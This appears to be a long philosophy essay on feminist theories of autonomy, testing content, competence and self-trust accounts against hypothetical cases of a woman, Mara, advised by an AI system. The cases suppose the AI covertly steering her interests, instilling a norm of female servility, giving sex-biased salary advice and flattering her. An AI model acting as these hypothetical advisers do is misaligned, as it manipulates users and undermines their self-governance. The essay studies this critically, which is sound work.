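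The definitions give different results for Mara's covert case. The system is trying to give her true beliefs and an aim that suits her, so on Noggle's definition it probably isn't manipulating her. But the system does meet Pepp and colleagues' condition, since it picked the essays because they were likely to make her want to restore the wetland. The system in the open case meets it too, since it gives its reasons because they are likely to persuade her. Pepp and colleagues state only a necessary condition, so they don't have to call open argument manipulation, but something else must then distinguish the two cases. A procedural theorist can't use Graff's proposal to distinguish them, because it relies on the idea of undermining autonomy, which procedural independence is supposed to help explain.

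### The open and covert cases

The cases differ in what Mara can correct for. In the open case, she knows that the system favours the wetland, so she can be sceptical of its arguments and look for what it has left out. She did both, so she passes. A judge should still check whether she has ever turned down its advice, since an adviser as persuasive as the one in the numerical example could weaken her judgment without hiding anything.

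In the covert case, everything Mara reads is true, but she may wrongly conclude from the run of essays and meetings that her own interests are leading her to the wetland. She can't allow for the system's choices because she doesn't know it made any. A judge can describe this distortion without a moral theory.

How much the steering matters depends on what persuaded Mara. If she chose the wetland mainly because everything seemed to favor it, her endorsement rests on a mistake and she fails the test. If she spent months on the site and came to love the place and the work, she is more like Holt, and the steering mostly determined where she looked. She then has a good claim to pass, but a weaker one than in the open case, because she never gave the other projects the same attention.

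A judge can also ask whether Mara could drop the aim. This test should count only losses and pressures that the adviser controls, because even in the open case she would miss the birds and the other volunteers after a few years. In the covert case, if she began to lose interest, the system might send her a moving essay about herons or arrange for the ecologist to call. Her endorsement would then depend on continued steering, even if she had first given it freely.

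Enoch allows that a person can make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding how she got it and endorsing it anyway, as long as her reasons for doing so don't have the same defect. For Mara, this would mean learning what the system did, having it stop, and giving the violins and the reading classes a proper chance. If she still wanted to restore the wetland some months later, the aim would then be hers, even if it had not been at first.

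## Testing the content of the aim

The procedural tests require a judge to investigate how Mara came to have her aim, but on a strong substantive account, knowing what the aim is may be enough to judge it. Defenders of such accounts give different reasons for ruling an aim out. Thomas Hill's is that it denies the person's moral equality, Anita Superson's is that it rests on the person's misjudgment of her own worth, and Susan Babbitt's is that it goes against the person's objective interests.

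### Hill: aims that deny one's equality

Hill blamed the deferential wife's servility on a failure of self-respect. As Carol Hay describes his view, this is a moral fault because a servile person publicly and systematically disavows her own moral status. People usually show a lack of respect for morality by violating someone else's rights, but the servile person shows it in how she treats her own moral status.

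A person can give something up without being servile. Someone who spends her Saturday helping a friend move house waives her claim to a free day, and she can do so because she knows the day is hers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009), Hill thinks the wife is confused about how a person can waive her rights and when she forfeits them.

Hill was explaining what is wrong with servility, but Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also treats Hill's explanation as an account of autonomy. On this reading, people who choose subservience lack autonomy because they make a special kind of moral mistake. Someone judging an aim can look for this mistake by asking whether the aim makes sense only if the person matters less than others.

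Restoring a wetland makes sense without that assumption, so Mara's aim passes in the open, covert and deferential cases. In the oppressive case, the judge has to describe the aim carefully, because looking after a husband and children is not servile. Many people do it while thinking their own interests matter as much as anyone's. But the system persuaded Mara that a woman's worth lies in service. Her aim fails because she is trying to earn a standing she already has.

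This verdict depends on counting part of Mara's reason as part of her aim. Doing the same in the deferential case could cause a problem, because there she adopts the wetland project out of a belief that her own view of what is worth doing doesn't count, and that belief also seems to deny her equality. A strong substantive theorist can reply that Mara is trying to be worthy through service in the oppressive case, whereas in the deferential case her low opinion of her judgment only explains why she took up the project. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that Hill's test cannot detect what is wrong in the deferential case.

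Two other objections to the wife's servility apply to Mara in the deferential case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marilyn Friedman's objection that the wife satisfies her husband's wishes without assessing them by her own principles, and so becomes an accomplice in whatever he pursues. Marcia Baron objects that the wife does not critically examine her reasons for deferring. The wife would have both faults even if her husband wanted only good things.

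### Superson: aims that misjudge one's own worth

Some philosophers test whether a desire is rational by asking whether the person would still have it if she were fully informed and free of psychosis. In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, Superson (2005) argues that slavish desires can pass these tests. She adds a requirement, inspired by Kant, that the person appreciate her own equal worth. Superson thinks a deformed desire, meaning one shaped by oppression, has features that make it irrational for such a person to adopt.

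The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three features of deformed desires. People form them in response to unjust social conditions. Satisfying them mainly benefits the unjust social order, although the person may gain something in the short run. They also typically involve deception about what the person wants or what is good for her. One example is a student who wants to date her professor because her culture has taught women to look to men for strength and security instead of developing these themselves.

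To apply Superson's test to Mara, a judge would:

1. imagine that Mara knows the relevant facts and is reasoning well
2. imagine that she also appreciates that she is worth as much as anyone else
3. ask whether it would be rational for her to adopt the aim, given where it came from and who benefits.

In the oppressive case, Mara would learn that the norm came from an unjust society and that she had given up painting and the theatre to satisfy it. If she already knew she was anyone's equal, she would have no reason to earn her worth by serving. She might still choose to spend more time with her children, but she would do it because she loved them.

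In the covert case, Mara would learn that the system had steered her. A person who appreciates her own equal worth might well object to being steered this way. But wanting to restore the wetland does not require Mara to think less of herself, so the aim passes.

Superson tests whether a desire is rational, but an irrational desire can still be a person's own. A gambler who bets on his birthday every week because he thinks it improves his odds is irrational, but few people would say that somebody else is governing him. Superson holds that deformed desires cannot be the agent's own, but to infer a lack of autonomy from irrationality, she needs to explain why a mistake about one's worth matters more than the gambler's mistake about odds.

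### Babbitt: aims against one's objective interests

Babbitt doubts that information would help the wife at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babbitt imagines the wife with what Rawls would give an ideal reasoner: competence in choosing means to her ends, full information and a vivid grasp of the consequences of her actions. Babbitt thinks the wife would still choose deference because being inferior to men is part of her social and historical identity, so better information might only make her better at serving.

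Babbitt holds that a life of autonomy is nevertheless in the wife's objective interests. But she could choose it only after a kind of conversion, in which serving stopped being the core of who she is. On this account, nobody can be fully autonomous while choosing against her objective interests.

Mara's wetland aim passes this test if the work is good for her, however she came to want it. Her aim in the oppressive case fails. But Mara should be easier to help than the wife, because she was a painter before she was a servant and could return to a sense of herself she already knows.

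But a conversion can lead a person away from her objective interests as well as toward them. Mara has already had one, when the system changed how she measures her worth. She now believes she has discovered what was good for her all along, and a woman who had just stopped being servile would believe the same. The experience of conversion can't show which of them is right, so Babbitt needs an independent account of objective interests. If that account includes an interest in autonomy, she also has to define autonomy before she can use those interests to test for it.

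### Charles: from scepticism to a strong account

Sonya Charles came to the strong approach after rejecting autonomy theory altogether. In her dissertation, *The Limits of 'Autonomy' for Feminist Theory* (2006), she argued that feminists could not usefully reconceive autonomy. She thought any theory of autonomy would require critical reflection, and would therefore value reason over emotion and assume that people's selves are fairly unified and open to introspection.

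Four years later, Charles developed her own strong substantive theory in *How should feminist autonomy theorists respond to the problem of internalized oppression?* (2010). She builds on Stoljar's argument against purely procedural accounts and replies to procedural theorists who distrust substantive ones. Stoljar cites her for the view that a preference to be enslaved or subservient cannot be autonomous. Mara's aim in the oppressive case is a form of subservience, but her wetland aim involves neither subservience nor enslavement.

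Content tests avoid one of the problems Charles raised in 2006. A woman may be unable to identify what caused her wish to serve, but someone else can still recognise it as a wish to serve. The problem returns if the theorist also requires critical reflection, as many strong theorists do.

### Good intentions and good content

The system's good intentions would not change any of these theorists' verdicts on the oppressive case. Mara's aim would have the same content if a cruel system had talked her into it, if her mother had taught it to her, or if she had thought of it herself after years of reflection. An advantage of these tests is that nobody can excuse a degrading aim by pointing to the kindness of whoever suggested it. But they also imply that no amount of careful thought could make the aim Mara's own, and procedural theorists find this consequence the hardest to accept.

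An aim with good content can pass these tests even if manipulation produced it. In the covert case, Mara's wetland aim passes although the system hid its steering from her. Beth's devotion to philosophy in Mele's example would also pass, although brainwashers instilled it, because philosophy degrades nobody and is probably good for her. One might conclude that strong accounts are false, since they count an implanted aim as a person's own.

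That conclusion follows only if good content is *sufficient* for an aim to be autonomous. If good content is only *necessary*, an aim with bad content cannot be autonomous, but an aim with acceptable content must also meet other conditions. An aim that has acceptable content but is not autonomous is therefore no argument against testing content.

Most of the theorists treat content as necessary:

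- **Stoljar** requires both true beliefs and critical reflection, according to Lee.
- **Superson** adds her condition about equal worth to the existing conditions on information and sanity.
- **Babbitt** holds that a person is not fully autonomous unless her choices fit her objective interests, which leaves room for further requirements.
- **Hill** explains why servile people go wrong. He does not say that every aim compatible with equality is a person's own.
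- **Charles** objects to *purely* procedural accounts, which is compatible with keeping some procedural conditions.

Oshana is harder to classify. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, groups her with Hill and Stoljar as a strong substantivist. Oshana also requires procedural independence, as Paul Benson notes in his chapter for Veltman and Piper, so she does not think a good social position is enough. But she doesn't restrict the content of aims. On her view, a newly released prisoner may be autonomous even if he wants to go back to prison, though he would lose his autonomy once he was back there.

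The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the sufficient version most clearly, saying that for strong accounts, preferences are autonomous "if and only if" their contents correspond to what is morally permissible or correct. Taken literally, this would make Beth's implanted aim autonomous. The sentence is probably loosely worded, since the same entry elsewhere describes the constraints on content as necessary conditions. If anyone does hold the sufficient version, Beth's case refutes it more clearly than the covert case does, because Mara may have made the aim her own by working on the marsh.

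A strong theorist who treats content as necessary still needs a procedural test to reach a verdict on the covert case. She is better placed to use one than a content-neutral theorist. If Stoljar is right that a procedural test needs a background moral theory, this is awkward for someone who wants to stay neutral, but a strong theorist has already given up neutrality. Her judgment of the covert case, however, does not depend on her content test. Of Mara's four cases, only the oppressive one gives a reason to have a content test.

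### Oppressive advice about harmless aims

An AI system could pass on oppressive norms without giving anyone an aim that a content test forbids. Suppose a woman and a man with the same experience ask a system what salary to request for the same job, and it suggests £38,000 to her and £42,000 to him. Or suppose it encourages new mothers to look for part-time work but doesn't mention it to new fathers. Neither wanting £38,000 nor wanting to work part-time is servile. The injustice lies in the difference between the advice given to women and to men, and each person sees only the advice they were given.

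Someone judging the woman's aim on its own would therefore find nothing wrong. To detect the bias, someone would have to send the system the same question many times, changing only the sex of the person asking, and compare the answers. Even then, her aim would pass Hill's test, because she can ask for £38,000 without denying that she is other people's equal.

Superson's test might do better, because it considers where a desire came from and who gains from it. A woman who appreciated her equal worth, and knew that the system suggested more to similar men, would probably ask for £42,000. But this depends on facts about the advice that can't be learned from the content of her aim. If AI systems do give such advice, anyone judging women's aims needs to look at how those aims formed, even when they seem harmless.

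### Governing oneself and being right

The best-known objection to strong accounts is that they confuse governing oneself with being able to discern what is true and good. Benson, who once held a view much like Stoljar's, makes this objection in his chapter for Veltman and Piper, where he calls the latter "orthonomy". A man who cheats on his taxes does wrong, and a man who buys a house he can't afford acts against his own interests. Both still seem to be governing themselves, which they wouldn't be if bad content were enough to defeat autonomy.

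Hill's account suggests restricting the forbidden content to mistakes about one's own standing. The tax cheat then remains autonomous, since he doesn't think he matters less than other people and, if anything, thinks he matters more. This avoids the absurd result that all wrongdoers lack autonomy, but it does not explain why this one mistake should undermine autonomy when others don't.

One explanation is that governing oneself means exercising authority over one's own life, so an aim that denies this authority undermines itself, like a king's decree that he has no right to issue decrees. But a king can use his authority to abdicate. Friedman makes a similar point about a woman who stays in an abusive marriage for religious reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the woman may know that staying endangers her future autonomy but rank other values above it.

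Babbitt can say that the wife's trouble is that she lacks a self capable of governing, not that she chooses wrongly. In Babbitt's words, a self defined by habitual servility is "not the kind of self to which a concept of autonomy can be applied". This answers the objection, because it no longer equates autonomy with choosing well. But it rules out too much. If the wife has no self that could be autonomous, then none of her aims are her own, not even her wish to learn Italian or to vote against her husband's party. The reply also doesn't fit Mara, who had a self capable of governing when she was painting.

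A bolder reply accepts the connection between self-rule and right-rule. On this view, people govern themselves by responding to what is really worth doing, and someone whose aims have no connection with real value is only driven by her own psychology. The reply is most plausible if it requires only the ability to respond to value, which people can have and still choose badly, as the tax cheat does. But then an aim's bad content is at most evidence that the person lacks this ability, and the theorist has replaced a strong account with one based on normative competence.

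The objection therefore succeeds against any account on which wrong or imprudent aims in general lack autonomy. It is less effective against an account that rules out only servile aims. Defenders of the narrower account can explain why a servile aim is bad for the person who has it and why others should not encourage it, but they have more trouble explaining why the aim is not her own.

### Who decides which aims to rule out?

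Even a narrow ban requires someone to say which aims are servile. Benson thinks there is more room for disagreement about this than Stoljar allows. Women in different societies may have strong reasons to go along with norms that feminists reject, and take ownership of what they do. He quotes Friedman's observation that traditionally subordinate feminine lives often "embody and express values worth caring about". Meyers complains that strong accounts "homogenize" people by fixing in advance what anyone can autonomously choose.

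Benson also thinks that a theory of autonomy should allow for women who accept an oppressive norm and later criticise it from within. Strong theorists can do this because they judge each aim separately. If Mara began to doubt that her worth depended on service, her aim of serving would still fail the test, but her new aim of finding out whether the system had been right would pass.

John Christman objects on political grounds to building a view of which values and relationships are acceptable into the definition of autonomy. He argues that citizens in a democracy should decide this through deliberation, and that a philosopher who writes it into the definition decides it for them in advance. Since Christman thinks that only autonomous people can participate fully in democracy, he regards this as close to silencing people who hold the values the definition rules out.

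Benson does not favor strong accounts, but thinks this objection goes too far. A person who fails to act autonomously on one occasion, because she is distracted or weak-willed, does not lose her right to take part in politics. So even if Mara's wish to serve were not her own, she could still vote for a party that promised to keep women at home. This reply preserves Mara's right to vote but leaves open who should draw up the list of forbidden aims.

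Serene Khader proposes a detailed way to decide which preferences are bad for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wants people from different cultures to work out together, through actual deliberation, what basic flourishing requires. She keeps the standard low so that people can agree on it, and includes things such as adequate nutrition. She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that made flourishing difficult, and the person might give it up in better conditions.

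A strong theorist could borrow this procedure to try to rule out Mara's aim of serving her family, but it might not work. Mara is well fed, safe and surrounded by people she loves, so a cross-cultural panel might well decide that her aim is consistent with basic flourishing. To rule it out, the panel would need a higher standard, and raising the standard would reduce agreement.

Khader would not use the procedure to judge autonomy. She thinks it false and condescending to say that people with adaptive preferences can't make their own decisions. Her view shows that a critic can condemn an aim for what it does to a person and still accept that the aim is the person's own.

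The people who decide must also agree on how to describe an aim. Martin discusses a university student who performed in violent, misogynistic pornography and told an interviewer that it made her feel like a "strong, independent woman". A strong account rules out her aim if it is described as submitting to men but accepts it if it is described as being independent. Martin thinks the distinctive feature of such cases is that the woman is pursuing the right value in a society that offers her poor ways of expressing it, and that strong accounts overlook this.

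An AI system would be a risky judge. In the oppressive case, the system sincerely believes that women flourish by serving their families. If it applied Babbitt's test to Mara, it would approve her new aim and might reject her painting as against her interests. A procedural test is less vulnerable to this error, because a system with false views about women could still report correctly that Mara had considered only one project.

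### Harmful and trivial aims

The content tests agree about Mara's original cases but can disagree about the many aims that are neither admirable nor degrading. For example, they can disagree if the system openly suggests that Mara sort gravel by colour and, after months of thought, she decides to make this her main occupation. They can also disagree if she instead chooses solo mountaineering, knowing its dangers.

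| | Restoring a wetland | Serving to earn her worth | Solo mountaineering | Sorting gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Superson | Passes | Fails | Passes, unless she thinks her life is worth little | Passes, unless she thinks she is fit for nothing better |
| Babbitt | Passes if it is good for her | Fails | Depends on whether safety matters more to her interests than achievement | Depends on whether her interests include using her talents |
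| Charles | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Hill and Charles object to subservience, and sorting gravel doesn't make anyone subservient, so their objection doesn't apply to Mara. This seems right. Her friends might think she was wasting her time, but it would be odd for them to conclude that someone else was running her life.

Babbitt's test could be much stricter, depending on what Mara's objective interests include. If they include developing her abilities, her gravel aim fails, and so do many hobbies to which people happily devote their retirement. If they include only freedom from subservience, her aim passes, but then the test rules out little that Hill's doesn't.

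For Superson, the answer depends on why Mara sorts gravel. She might find the work restful and like the look of the finished rows. Or she might think that a person like her could never do anything more important. Her days would look the same either way, so a judge would have to find out what she thinks of herself.

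## Testing the person's judgment and self-regard

Weak substantive accounts leave Mara free to sort gravel or restore a wetland, but they set conditions on her judgment or her attitude toward herself. Some require normative competence, the ability to judge by the standards that apply to one's choices. Others require self-regard, meaning that she trusts her own judgment or considers herself worthy to act on it. A person can have either without the other. A confident fanatic may be unable to see that his cause is cruel, and someone who sees clearly what is worth doing may be too timid to do it.

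### Wolf and the dictator's son

*Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2010) quotes the philosopher Susan Wolf's best-known example, the story of JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo follows his father through his working days and grows up wanting to be like him. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a resounding yes.

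JoJo passes Frankfurt's test, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible for his actions, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. She therefore keeps the requirement in accounts like Frankfurt's that a person's deepest self govern her desires, and adds that this self must be sane. Wolf takes this idea of sanity from a legal rule about insanity, under which a sane defendant knows what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong.

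Wolf thinks JoJo is not fully responsible because his values are mistaken and he can't help being mistaken. The fact that his father formed those values isn't enough to explain this, since other people form everyone's values. Wolf reaches the same conclusion about many slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists whose societies encouraged them.

Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, explain how Wolf developed the idea in her 1990 book *Freedom within Reason*. She holds that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which means being able to know what is true and good and to act on that knowledge. This leads to an asymmetry between praise and blame. Wolf thinks a woman who dives in to save a drowning boy deserves praise even if her moral commitment is so strong that she could not have stood by. But if a terrible childhood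 made someone unable to do right, Wolf thinks he does not deserve blame for doing wrong.

Fischer and Ravizza reject the asymmetry. In their counterexample, Joe plans to push a child off a pier. Another man, Max, has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would make him do it if he wavered. Joe never wavers, so the device does nothing. He could not have avoided pushing the child, yet he is plainly to blame. This is a good objection to making blame depend on whether a person could have done otherwise. But it doesn't show that JoJo is to blame, because nothing in the example suggests that Joe is unable to see that murder is wrong.

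Wolf's condition concerns responsibility, so using it to test whether an aim is a person's own requires a further step. In her 1990 book, she uses "autonomy" for a kind of ultimate control in which nothing outside the self determines what the self is like, and she denies that responsibility requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats her view as an account of autonomy but warns against moving too quickly between responsibility and autonomy. JoJo's upbringing, for example, might excuse him even if his cruelty is entirely his own.

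Many people don't agree that JoJo's upbringing excuses him. Faraci and Shoemaker asked students to rate a dictator's blameworthiness from 1 to 7, giving each of three versions of the story to 30 students. A dictator whose childhood wasn't described averaged 5.8. JoJo, raised in isolation from the outside world, averaged 4.77, and nobody rated him completely blameless. A JoJo who had also spent a year in a country whose leaders respected their people averaged 4.93, which was not significantly different. The students seem to have thought that a bad upbringing reduces blame without removing it. Although they weren't rating whether JoJo's aims were his own, their answers make his case weak support for a competence test of ownership.

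Faraci and Shoemaker also point out that JoJo may not know that cruelty is wrong, but that this doesn't show he is unable to know it. Anyone applying a competence test has to show that the person is unable to know it.

### Benson's local standards

Paul Benson's early account of normative competence does not require access to objective morality. To be competent, a person must be aware of the standards that apply to her conduct, appreciate them, and be able to use them to evaluate what she might do, though she can still choose badly. The standards come from the people and institutions she is connected to through family, friendship, work and neighbourhood.

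These local standards may be oppressive. Benson wrote that where prevailing norms trivialise women's contributions and deny them dignity, free agency can look like "a self-destructive goal" for them. He suggested that oppressed groups develop alternative norms together, for instance through consciousness-raising, in which women compare their experiences and question what they have learned to accept.

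The remedy doesn't help a judge faced with someone who hasn't yet done this. The student in Benson's example, who thinks her natural looks lower her worth, is an expert in the fashion industry's norms and judges herself by them very skillfully. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, calling her incompetent requires some other standpoint, and Benson's account doesn't supply one. Wolf's does, but only by assuming that some values are better than others and that people can discover which. Wolf allows that there may be no single best choice, so the wetland, the violins and the reading classes could all be good choices for Mara.

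An AI adviser makes Benson's problem worse, because someone who talks to it every day might reasonably count it among her connections. In the oppressive case, Mara's devotion to her family is exemplary by the system's standards but a waste of talent by her theatre friends' standards. Benson's test does not specify which standards she should be able to use. If she drifted away from her friends and talked mostly to the system, she might regularly encounter only its standards, and she would count as competent by them.

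### Would she have noticed a worthless aim?

Suppose the system had recommended that Mara sort gravel by colour, and had argued for this as warmly and fluently as it argued for the wetland project. If she would have taken it up just as gladly, she has a worthwhile aim but can't tell it from a worthless one.

Competence has to require more than being right, or Mara would be competent, and so would anyone with a good enough adviser. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a woman, Martha, who saves a drowning child only because someone else activates a device in her brain. Saving the child was right, but they don't think she is responsible for the rescue. Wolf can agree, because she thinks responsibility requires the ability to act for the right reasons.

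A test would be too demanding, though, if it required that a person would have noticed any mistake in her values no matter how she had acquired them. Hardly anyone with a settled moral outlook would pass, since most people would have been just as sure of a different outlook if their parents had taught them that one.

Wolf's rescuer suggests a more reasonable requirement. She could not have stood by while the boy drowned, but if he had only been playing, she would presumably have stayed on the beach. Whether she acts depends on whether he is drowning, which is also what makes the rescue right. If Mara would lose interest in restoring the wetland on learning that the work would flood her neighbours' homes and bring back no birds, her aim similarly depends on what makes the wetland worth restoring. Her aim depends on the system instead if she would lose interest only when it changed its recommendation.

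To respond to what is worth doing, Mara needs some way to tell when the system is wrong. Without one, she will still end up with good projects if the system recommends only good ones and she always follows it, but the system distinguishes good projects from bad ones and she can only follow it. One might reply that she responds to what is worth doing through the system, as a sailor steers north with a compass. But a competent sailor can tell when the compass is wrong, perhaps because the coast is on the wrong side of the boat.

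Mara could miss some errors and still be competent. A false soil survey might fool her, as it would fool most people, but that wouldn't show that she can't judge what is worth doing. She might also have sound judgment in general but be unable to resist one unusually persuasive adviser, just as some people judge well except when they have been drinking. That is another reason for a judge to compare how she does with and without the system.

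Mara's competence is easier to investigate than the effects of JoJo's childhood, because nobody can raise him again with a kinder father. A judge can have the system write its strongest case for sorting gravel and give it to Mara along with the case for restoring the wetland. If she is competent, she should be able to explain what restoring the wetland would do for the birds, for other people or for her that sorting gravel would not. The judge should tell her that this is a test, because secretly talking her into a worthless project to see whether she noticed would be another case of covert steering.

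In the open case, Mara disputed some of the system's reasons and would probably pass easily. In the covert case, she has spent months reading about marshes and getting to know the people who restore them, so she can probably say what is good about the work even though she doesn't know how she came to it. The result is less clear in the oppressive case, because she may have lost her ability to question the norm of service.

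In the deferential case, Mara might compare the projects well if someone persuaded her to try. She adopted the wetland without comparing them, and would have adopted the gravel in the same way. Since Wolf and Benson define competence as an ability, she can satisfy their condition without having used that ability to settle on her aim.

### Lee's objection

Competence tests apply to people who dominate others as well as to people who are dominated. Lee thinks this is a serious problem for Stoljar's version. Lee takes from Diana Meyers the example of an "unregenerate macho male" who believes that a real man overpowers his wife, and who sometimes beats her and respects himself for it. His society taught him this, and he does not see that what he does is cruel. He lacks competence, so on Stoljar's account he is not autonomous.

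Lee compares the man who hits his wife with the women in Luker's study who risked pregnancy, and finds it implausible that he and they are equally non-autonomous. Lee attributes the difference to their social standing. A woman who used contraception might get a reputation for sleeping around and lose her chance of marriage, while a man who stopped hitting his wife might at worst seem soft to his friends. Lee thinks that because the man could abandon his norm without losing much, he has more autonomy than the women and others should hold him liable for what he does.

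Wolf's followers could accept that he and the women are alike in this respect, since she already includes male chauvinists among those who are not fully responsible. This is easier to accept if legal and social penalties don't depend on autonomy. A court could remove the husband from the house and make him pay compensation without deciding whether his aims are his own. Lee considers separating liability from autonomy, but thinks this would leave out too much about the man's social role.

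A competence theorist might instead deny that the man lacks the ability. His wife's fear and injuries are in front of him every day, and he benefits from ignoring them. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that their students blamed JoJo because they thought he should have known better, and many violent husbands should know better too. But this reply covers only men who could see the cruelty if they looked, so the test would still treat a few men the way Lee fears.

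The best reply is that Lee is mostly comparing people's lives, while a competence test judges their aims. Lee is explicitly concerned with what makes someone an autonomous person overall, which takes more than the capacity for autonomous desires. Suppose the system that persuaded Mara to serve her family also persuaded her brother, with equally good arguments over the same length of time, that a man's worth lies in being obeyed. He would have far more control over his household than she has over hers, as Lee's account predicts. Yet it would be strange to say that his aim was his own and hers was not, when both had accepted a falsehood about their worth in the same way. The equal treatment that Lee objects to seems correct for judging whether an aim is someone's own.

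### Govier and McLeod on self-trust

Trudy Govier argues that self-trust is necessary even for procedural autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people can rely on their own reflection only if they have a sense of their basic competence and worth and can keep it when others criticise them. Her examples are victims of rape and incest, who often blamed and devalued themselves afterwards and came to doubt their own judgment. This made them less able to rely on their reasoning, even though it had not become worse.

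Carolyn McLeod describes self-trust as optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity. She discusses Anna, who had a miscarriage six weeks into a pregnancy and was in emotional turmoil. People often respond to such a loss with remarks like "it was a blessing in disguise", which treat grief as out of place. Anna came to feel unable to put her own emotions into words. Other people's failure to take her feelings seriously was enough to cause this, without anyone arguing that she was a poor judge of them. An AI system that met all of Mara's doubts with cheerful reassurance might affect her similarly.

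McLeod adds that self-trust must be justified, so overestimating one's competence is as much of a problem as underestimating it. This matters when an adviser flatters. In *Free Agency and Self-Esteem* (Allen 2008), a supervisor gets an insecure employee to do a menial task by regularly telling her that nobody else in the department can do it right. If an AI system praised all Mara's ideas in this way, she might trust herself completely and hold firm against criticism, which would seem to meet Govier's condition but not McLeod's.

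Requiring self-trust to be justified fits the idea that it matters because it lets people use abilities they really have. But it also lets an observer deny that someone is autonomous on the grounds that she is less capable than she thinks. That invites the paternalism that worries procedural theorists, especially if the observer is a system that is usually right.

### The physician's wife

In a 1994 article, Benson defended his requirement of self-worth by imagining a passionate, imaginative woman who is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, regards her as ill and unstable because of her temperament. She becomes helpless and disoriented and stops thinking of herself as fit to act. She doesn't resist, because a scientific establishment that she and her society respect supports her husband's reasons. Benson holds that she can still reflect critically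 but has lost her autonomy.

The husband in Benson's example, a physician, misleads his wife inadvertently by giving a diagnosis that his profession generally accepted at the time. Allen contrasts him with the husband in the 1944 film *Gaslight*, who tries to convince his wife that she is losing her mind so that she won't discover he is after something valuable hidden in the house. Benson's physician is sincere, though not necessarily kind. Still, his case is the closest in this literature to a well-meaning AI system, because Benson's verdict doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted to harm or deceive the wife. A system that sincerely but mistakenly told a user she was too unstable to make her own decisions could undermine her autonomy in the same way.

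In the deferential case, Mara reaches her low opinion of her judgment herself, perhaps by noticing over the years that other people and machines usually had better answers. Nobody gives her a diagnosis or teaches her that women, or people like her, are inferior. Benson can still find that she lacks autonomy, because he requires her to regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct, whether or not oppression caused her doubt. If a friend asked Mara why she was restoring a wetland, she could repeat the system's reasons, but she would not think it was up to her to say whether they were good.

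An adviser can also do this kind of damage by telling the truth. Allen observes that constantly pointing out a person's real faults, as though they could not be fixed, can leave her as unable to evaluate herself as flattery would. An AI system that accurately corrected a user's every mistake might have this effect without saying anything false or unkind.

### Modesty and unfitness to decide

Relying on a better-informed adviser doesn't usually involve a low opinion of oneself. Allen mentions someone who takes an umbrella because of a weather forecast that turns out to be wrong. That person has acted on a falsehood but hasn't lost any freedom. Mara could similarly accept that the system knows more about soil and water than she does, and even that it is better at predicting which projects she will still enjoy in a year. These beliefs are about her knowledge, and they may be accurate. In the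 deferential case, she instead believes that her own view of what is worth doing doesn't count.

A judge could tell modesty from deference by asking Mara what she would do if the system recommended a project that bored her. A modest person might ask the system what she was missing, try the project for a week, and then say no. A deferential person would take her boredom as another sign of her poor judgment and carry on with the project.

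Accurate modesty is a problem for McLeod because it is unclear what someone's competence should be measured against. If self-trust were justified only in people who judged as well as the best available adviser, better AI systems would make people less autonomous even if they never used those systems and their own judgment stayed the same. A chess player doesn't become incompetent to choose her own moves when someone invents a program that can beat her. McLeod's condition is more plausible if it requires Mara to judge well enough for the decision at hand. To choose a main project, she needs to know roughly what the work involves and notice what she cares about, and most adults can do both.

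A person with a poor record of choices need not conclude that he is unfit to decide. A man who has chosen three unsuitable careers has good reason to ask for advice about the fourth, but that doesn't mean his adviser should choose for him or that what he wants from work no longer matters. If his record is so bad that he would not be justified in trusting himself with the choice, McLeod's condition implies that he lacks autonomy in that area. Benson could still count him as autonomous, as long as he regarded himself as answerable for what he did.

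### The tests applied to Mara

| | Open | Covert | Deferential | Oppressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf's competence | Passes | Passes if she can say what makes the work worthwhile | May pass, since she may have the ability without using it | Uncertain |
| Benson's early competence | Passes | Passes | May pass, for the same reason | Passes by the system's standards, though perhaps not by her friends' |
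| Govier's self-trust | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes only if her sense of worth would survive criticism of her service |
| McLeod's justified self-trust | Passes | Probably passes | Fails | Probably fails |
| Benson's self-worth | Passes | Passes | Fails | Probably passes |

The self-regard tests fail Mara in the deferential case and pass her in the open one, which most of the procedural tests and all the content tests could not do. This is a strong point in their favour, since the aim, the adviser and the reasons are the same in both cases.

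These tests don't detect the steering in the covert case, because Mara trusts herself throughout. McLeod might worry that she overestimates her ability to find projects for herself, since she wrongly thinks she found this one, but that doesn't make her a bad judge of the project. Her self-trust is more at risk if she finds out about the steering. She might then wonder which of her other interests the system had arranged, and stop relying on any of them. So a system that steered her for her own good could leave her less able to govern herself than if it had never helped.

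The tests give different results in the oppressive case. Mara trusts her judgment and could explain to anyone why she gave up painting, so she seems to meet Benson's condition. Stoljar objects that Benson's student may likewise feel fully able to answer for her beauty treatments by the standards she accepts. People who have embraced an oppressive norm often defend it confidently. McLeod has better grounds for failing Mara, because McLeod takes self-trust to include a moral attitude of affirming one's own worth, and Mara thinks she has to earn hers. Whether Mara meets Govier's condition depends on how secure her confidence is, and it is not very secure if one bad week with the children would convince her that she was worthless.

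### Are these conditions really procedural?

Philosophers disagree about whether self-regard conditions build values into the definition of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Govier's self-trust condition as compatible with a neutral procedural account, because people may need self-trust simply to reflect well. It classifies McLeod's condition as weakly substantive, because she thinks autonomous people try to meet moral responsibilities to themselves.

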